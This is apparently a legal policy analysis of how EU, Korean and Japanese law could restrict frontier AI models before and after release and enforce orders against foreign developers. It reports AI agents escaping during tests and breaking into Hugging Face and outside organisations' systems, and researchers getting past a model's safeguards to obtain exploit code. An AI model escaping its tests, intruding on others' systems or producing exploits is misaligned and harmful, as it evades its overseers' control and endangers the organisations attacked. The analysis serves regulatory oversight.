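The wording of Article 93 leaves some room for restricting a model before its release. The Commission can ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market" of a model, and such a restriction could logically apply before the model has any customers. It would also be odd if the Commission had to wait for a dangerous model to be released before it could act. EU courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave a power with little practical effect, and waiting for release would leave this power with little effect on an open-weight model.

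The definitions, however, suggest that the Commission cannot request restrictions on an unreleased model. A provider is a company that develops a model *and* places it on the market, so the developer of an unreleased model is not yet its provider. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still in development, so the developer could argue that there is no model to restrict and no provider to receive the request. The Commission's emergency power to prevent a model from being made available is better suited to an upcoming release, but using it requires evidence of an infringement, which is hard to find before the main duties apply.

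The developer probably has the better argument while a wholly new model stays inside the company. Its position is weaker if the announced release is an upgraded version of a model already on sale in Europe. Under the guidelines, further training by the same provider is part of the existing model's lifecycle and does not create a new model, so the Commission could ask the provider to restrict the existing model to its current version.

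A developer might also have made a model available before anyone can use it. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, treats an offer that could lead to actual supply, such as an advertising campaign for a finished product, as supply. This might cover a developer that has finished training a model and is taking orders from European companies. A blog post announcing next month's launch is much further from an offer. The Blue Guide does not bind the courts, and no court has applied this idea to an AI model.

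### Use inside the developer

Developers often use their best models internally before the public can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones, according to Pistillo. It is an open question whether the AI Act applies while a model is used only internally.

The Act covers putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". An American company therefore seems to put a system into service when it gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding agent.

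For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. Arguably, a company does this when it uses a model in its own business, because that is a commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo doubts that this fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and prefers an argument from Recital 97. Under that recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. A model needs tools, software and permissions to do much useful work, so nearly every model that a company uses internally is part of a system.

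The best objection comes from the same recital, under which the duties on models do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An assistant that drafts the minutes of staff meetings would be exempt. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that writes most of the code for the company's next product, because the company might be unable to deliver the product on time without it. The Act therefore probably covers some of the internal use that matters most, provided the use has a sufficient connection to the Union.

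Even then, the Commission could do little to stop the developer from using the model internally. If the Commission ordered the model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer could comply by cutting off its staff in Dublin while its engineers in San Francisco kept using it. The Commission could request better containment, but only after an evaluation that raised serious concern. Most work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, takes place on servers outside the EU. The EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on this and other subjects on 9 October 2026, according to the Commission.

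### The summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations, as Stanciuc recounts. By 1 August the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission later sent both companies formal requests for information.

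Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the incidents fall outside the Act. He told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape means the company has put it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also reports the opposing view of an unnamed Commission official. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

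The comparison shows why people outside the laboratory should care, but it is not a legal basis. The rules on models depend on whether a model has been placed on the market, not on the effects of an accident. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to that company in any ordinary sense. The limit on real-world testing helps the Commission a little, because these tests did reach real computers, but the definition covers a planned trial of a system, and the companies had not planned to test their agents on outsiders.

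Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has better support in the Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. The Code also requires its signatories to assess the risks of loss of control and cyber offence. The companies would reply that Article 55 describes the duties of providers and does not cancel the exemption for testing.

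The Commission's case would be much stronger for models that were already on the market. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, so it would not cover any tests of Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 that took place after those models went on sale in Europe. The Commission could then treat the break-ins as evidence that Anthropic had misjudged what a marketed model might do. This differs from the argument Bloomberg's sources made about internal research, and the Commission would have to establish the dates and model versions involved.

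So Scannell is probably right about a model that no European customer has ever used, but his statement is too broad for one already on sale. A break-in alone would not prove a breach, because a reasonable risk assessment can still turn out wrong. The Commission would have to show what the company knew or should have tested.

The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, and EU law does not allow penalties for conduct that predates them. To fine a company, the Commission would therefore need to show that the company's failure continued after that date.

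Other laws may apply even if the AI Act does not. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Korea and Japan before release

The lifecycle duty in Korea's Article 32 would naturally cover training and testing, and a system can pass the computation threshold long before anyone buys it.

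But the duty falls on an AI business operator, and a developer counts as one only if it both develops and provides AI. A new company with no product is therefore not an operator. OpenAI is already an operator because it offers ChatGPT in Korea, so MSIT could argue that OpenAI's lifecycle duties extend to its next system. OpenAI could reply that it does not yet provide that system, and that the Act applies to conduct abroad only when it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. An unreleased system on American servers normally affects neither.

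OpenAI's argument is stronger if the system was developed abroad, while MSIT's is stronger if it was developed in Seoul by a company that already sells AI. As in the EU, a developer that releases a system could have to account for its earlier work. In either case, MSIT would have to find a violation before it could forbid the release. MSIT probably has no power over a system that a developer uses only for its own work, since the developer does not provide it to anyone.

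If a test in Korea led to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, MSIT would face the same question about a company's duties before release. The effect on people in Korea would overcome the objection about conduct abroad, but the test would still not be a product.

Japan's government faces fewer legal obstacles before release, because guidance under Article 16 does not depend on a model being on the market. Officials can give guidance on a model in training, a planned release or internal use, though the developer can decline to follow it. The binding powers the government is planning would not obviously help at this stage, because the November outline covers only services with a certain amount of use in Japan, which an unreleased model does not have.

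### A release announced for next week

On Monday 18 January 2027, an American developer announces that it will release a new model worldwide in seven days. That afternoon, an employee sends the authorities in Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo internal results showing that the model can guide an amateur through breaking into a power company's control systems. The developer already sells an older model in all three markets.

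The Commission would probably begin by asking for a delay. If the developer has signed the Code, officials can ask how it found the risk acceptable and whether it will hold the model back until it has better safeguards. These questions are awkward for a company that has promised to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but it can answer that its criteria allow the release.

If the developer refuses, the Commission could send an Article 93 request before the release, relying on any orders the company has already taken from European customers. The company would object that the model was not yet on the market. Waiting until the release on 25 January would remove most of that objection. The Commission could prepare the request in advance and send it that morning under the exception for urgent cases, because the ordinary hearing period of ten working days would run until 2 February even if it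 began on Tuesday.

For a hosted model, the Commission should wait until release before sending its request. The provider can cut off European users as soon as it receives the request, so they would have the model for only a few hours, and the Commission avoids a dispute over whether it acted too early. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may download it in those few hours. The Commission should then take the legal risk and send the request before publication, because downloaded weights cannot be retrieved, while a court can later annul a mistaken request.

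MSIT's grace period might have ended by the release date. During the week before the release, the ministry could question the developer, but it would struggle to find a violation that justified an order, because the leaked results show that the developer tested for the danger but not that it failed to reduce the danger. If the developer released the system on the 25th without adequate safeguards, MSIT could investigate a possible breach of Article 32, but people would already be using the system.

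On Monday evening, the Japanese government could ask the developer for a delay without having to decide whether the model is on the market or whether anyone has broken a rule. It could also use the week to warn Japanese power companies, which can check and repair their own systems even if the developer refuses to wait.

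## Making a foreign developer obey

American companies develop most of the leading frontier models. European, Korean or Japanese law can apply to such a company even if a regulator there cannot collect a fine from it. A regulator that collects the fine may still be unable to switch the model off, because the servers and the people who run them are in another country.

### How far an order extends

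Establishing that the law applies to a foreign developer is the easiest part of making it obey. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether or not the company is established in the EU. Korea's Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Japan's planned rules would cover foreign providers whose services are used enough in Japan. A developer that sells subscriptions in all three places would struggle to argue that these laws do not apply to it, though DeepSeek made a similar argument in Italy.

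An order applies to a smaller territory than the law behind it. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the EU but not worldwide, because the Act defines making available as supply on the Union market. Similarly, the Court of Justice held in 2019 that EU privacy law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide, even when a person was entitled to have them removed in Europe.

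This limit matters most for a model that helps with cyberattacks. If a provider cut off every customer in the EU, an attacker in São Paulo could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon. Withdrawing a model from the EU would do more to prevent harm to its users there, such as harm from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

### What a refusal would cost

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, and refuses to take its model off the market.

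| | Maximum fine for refusing | For this developer | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| Korea, Article 40 order | 30 million won | About $21,000 | 13 seconds |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | None | None |
| Japan, planned bill, as reported | 100 million yen | About $628,000 | Under 7 minutes |

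The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of its turnover, a larger share than any large developer would face.

Even a maximum fine of $1.5 billion might not be enough to make a developer obey. If the model brought in $5 billion a year in the EU, its revenue would match the fine in about 110 days. The developer would lose less than that revenue by withdrawing the model, because running it is expensive and many customers would move to the developer's other models. But a company that expected the withdrawal to last for years could still decide that paying the fine was cheaper.

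The Commission has no clear power to fine a developer for each day it refuses to comply over a model. The daily penalties for AI systems could reach about $6.8 million a day for this developer, but only if one of its products broke a rule on systems. For the model itself, the Commission's best substitute is a second fine if the developer still refuses after the first. That would require new preliminary findings and at least another 21 days for the developer to reply.

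The Commission would then have to collect the fine. Courts in the member states enforce the Commission's fines, but American courts traditionally do not enforce other countries' penal laws, as Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825. The Commission would have to look for the developer's assets inside the Union, which might include bank accounts, shares in an Irish subsidiary and money owed by European customers. A subsidiary's own property is harder to take, because the subsidiary is legally a separate company and the fine is addressed to the provider.

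Fines can fail to make a foreign company comply when it has little in Europe to seize, as with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. France's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for collecting photographs of people in France. Clearview responded that it had no premises or customers in the EU. The next year, the authority demanded a further €5.2 million in accumulated daily penalties because the company still had not complied. When the Dutch authority imposed its own fine in 2024, it noted that earlier fines did not seem to have changed Clearview's conduct. A frontier developer with millions of paying users in Europe is easier to pressure than Clearview because it has European income to lose.

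In Korea, collection hardly matters at this level of fine, and MSIT's grace period has put even that fine on hold in most cases.

### Local representatives

The EU and Korea both require some foreign developers to appoint a representative in their territory. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint one in writing before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they present systemic risks. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps the documents for ten years, and gives the AI Office information on request. The Office can address the representative instead of the provider, so a developer cannot delay a case by claiming that it was never notified abroad.

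But the representative has no control over the model, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine only the provider. The representative must also end its mandate, and tell the Office why, if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. A representative whose client openly refused to withdraw a model would therefore probably have to resign, leaving the Commission without a local contact in the middle of the dispute. Unless the developer then appointed a replacement, it would breach Article 54 as well, which might support another fine but would not stop the model from running.

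Korea's duty to appoint a representative applies to operators that have no address or office in the country and exceed one of the thresholds in the Enforcement Decree. The main ones are total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, and an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative submits the developer's safety results to MSIT, and if it breaks the Act in doing so, the law treats the breach as the developer's. The representative cannot suspend a service that someone else runs from abroad.

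Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative, but the Companies Act requires foreign companies that do continuous business in Japan to register one. In 2022 the government pressed dozens of foreign technology companies to comply. Registration gives officials someone to send a request to, but does not oblige the company to agree.

### Internet providers, app stores and cloud companies

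An authority that cannot make a foreign developer obey might turn to the companies that carry the developer's service. In the EU, its power to do so depends on whether it is acting against a product or a model.

The AI Office's last resort against a dangerous chatbot is to have internet companies restrict access to its website. This power comes from the 2019 market surveillance regulation, and Article 74 of the AI Act extends it to "all AI systems". An app store could also receive an order, because under the Act any company in the supply chain that makes a system available is a distributor. Apple or Google might object, though, that it only hosts other people's apps.

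Article 74 does not extend the regulation to models. If the Commission had only an Article 93 request, it could not order an internet provider to block anything or a cloud company to stop selling access. The Digital Services Act does not prevent national courts and authorities from ordering a host to end an infringement, but their power to do so must come from another law. The Commission would therefore depend on whatever powers each member state had created.

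The Digital Services Act also lets anyone notify an online platform of illegal content. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner used it to report the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google after DeepSeek had not complied with her request to remove the app from German app stores. Both companies had to examine the notice but could disagree with it. An authority could send a similar notice about an app whose developer had refused to withdraw the underlying model, and many platforms would probably rather remove the app than defend it.

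Korea's AI Basic Act gives no power to block access to a model. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model may be an AI business operator, so MSIT could investigate it and give it orders. But MSIT can give a company orders only over that company's own violations, and its guidelines place the frontier safety duties on the developer, not the reseller. Korean internet providers regularly block foreign gambling and pornography sites under a separate law that lists types of illegal information. That law was written for published content, and a chatbot that explains how to break into a hospital's network does not clearly fall under it.

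Blocking a website raises a constitutional problem in Japan. In 2018 the government urged internet providers to block three manga piracy sites, and the telecoms group NTT agreed. Critics objected that a provider has to inspect its customers' traffic to block a site, which conflicts with the constitutional secrecy of communications. Plans for a blocking law stalled that autumn. The government would probably do better to ask app stores and cloud companies for help, since they can stop supplying a product without monitoring anyone's connection.

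Cloud companies are the most promising of these targets because much business use of frontier models passes through them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have data centres, staff and large contracts in Europe, Korea and Japan, so they would find an order much harder to ignore than a distant developer would. Website blocks are easier to avoid.

### The American order of June 2026

The US government has already made a developer withdraw a frontier model in one evening. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers. The order expressly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

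The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others could check it by running the same test on models already on sale.

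Officials first asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, but it resisted. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, a notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the letter as quoted by the technology site Gizmodo. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone but said publicly that it disagreed.

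The order's legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which does not easily justify cutting off ordinary users in Canada.

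A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the server. The software industry has relied on three advisory opinions, issued by the Commerce Department between 2009 and 2014, to argue that remote access alone is not an export. A bill to bring remote access under export controls was still before Congress in June, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

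The department might argue that access amounts to a transfer of technology because a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States exclude that version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not bring software under those rules, it is hard to see why distillation should bring access to a model under them.

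In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took a more favourable view of the government's case. He called the legal framework "facially plausible", partly because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which targeted the models rather than particular answers.

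No court decided the matter while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. By then Commerce had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Both models were available again on 1 July.

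The executive order still disclaims licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, now calls the system "voluntary" in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) also treated it as licensing in practice. The government had not published its framework by then, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American developer could tell the AI Office that it was not allowed to hand over a model for evaluation. The Commission could fine the developer for refusing access, but the developer might fear the US government's response more than the fine.

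### A home government and a market

The June episode is strong evidence that a developer's home government can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours, even on a legal theory that might have failed in court. Anthropic's executives live in the United States and could face criminal charges there. The company also relies heavily on federal contracts, and its main cloud partners are American. The Commission has none of this leverage, although its maximum fine is large.

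The order is much weaker evidence about what the EU, Korea or Japan could achieve as markets, since none of them has yet demanded that an unwilling American developer withdraw a frontier model. But the order does suggest that Japan should not rely too heavily on requests. Anthropic declined a request from its own government, then obeyed an order about the same model within hours. The company thought the evidence was thin, so a better-supported request might have succeeded, but a developer could also call Japanese officials' evidence thin.

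Allied governments could instead ask Washington to act. Export controls restrict foreign access, so if the Commerce Department is reading the law correctly, it could cut off European or Japanese users of a dangerous model faster than their own authorities could. But American officials would have to agree that the model was dangerous, and they could also cut off a model that an ally wanted to keep. The June order denied allied governments a model important to their security, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the order as an example of the risk of relying too heavily on certain models.

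### Why a developer might comply anyway

A large market gives a developer reasons to comply besides fines. The EU has about 450 million people, Japan about 120 million and Korea about 50 million. European banks and hospitals have their own regulators, and many would hesitate to keep using a model after the Commission had asked its provider to withdraw it. A developer that refused could still lose some of those customers, along with their orders for its other models.

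Threatening to leave the market would not help the developer much if the authority wants a model withdrawn, since leaving would also withdraw it. The threat is stronger if the developer says it will remove all its models, including those that hospitals use safely, or if the authority wants the model changed instead.

Investors also put some pressure on developers to comply. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, has filed papers for a stock market listing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility with the Trump administration could hinder the listing. A dispute with Brussels would worry investors less, because the Commission cannot switch off the company's models worldwide. But a company preparing to sell shares would still have to explain a possible fine of 3% of its turnover.

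In its June statement, Anthropic also supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An Article 93 request that followed an evaluation and a hearing would come much closer to that standard than the Commerce Department's letter did, so Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse. But the company was responding to its own government, and it might not support giving the same power to every country where it has customers.

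American trade pressure can make a safety order harder to enforce. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. Two months later, Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. A developer that expected the American government's support would be more willing to refuse an order, and officials in Brussels or Seoul would have to weigh the order against the risk to car exports. They could cite the June order in reply, since it would be hard for the American government to maintain that no government should ever halt a commercial model on safety grounds.

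These pressures are weakest against a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and earns little abroad. A letter on Senator Adam Schiff's website (US Senate, 2026) warned in August that unpredictable American controls were increasing the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A European withdrawal of an American model could have the same effect, leaving some customers with models that nobody can recall. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can help with published weights only at certain chokepoints. For a European, Korean or Japanese authority, the nearest equivalents to those chokepoints are the local companies that host the model or build products on it, because they have assets and customers in its jurisdiction even if the developer does not.
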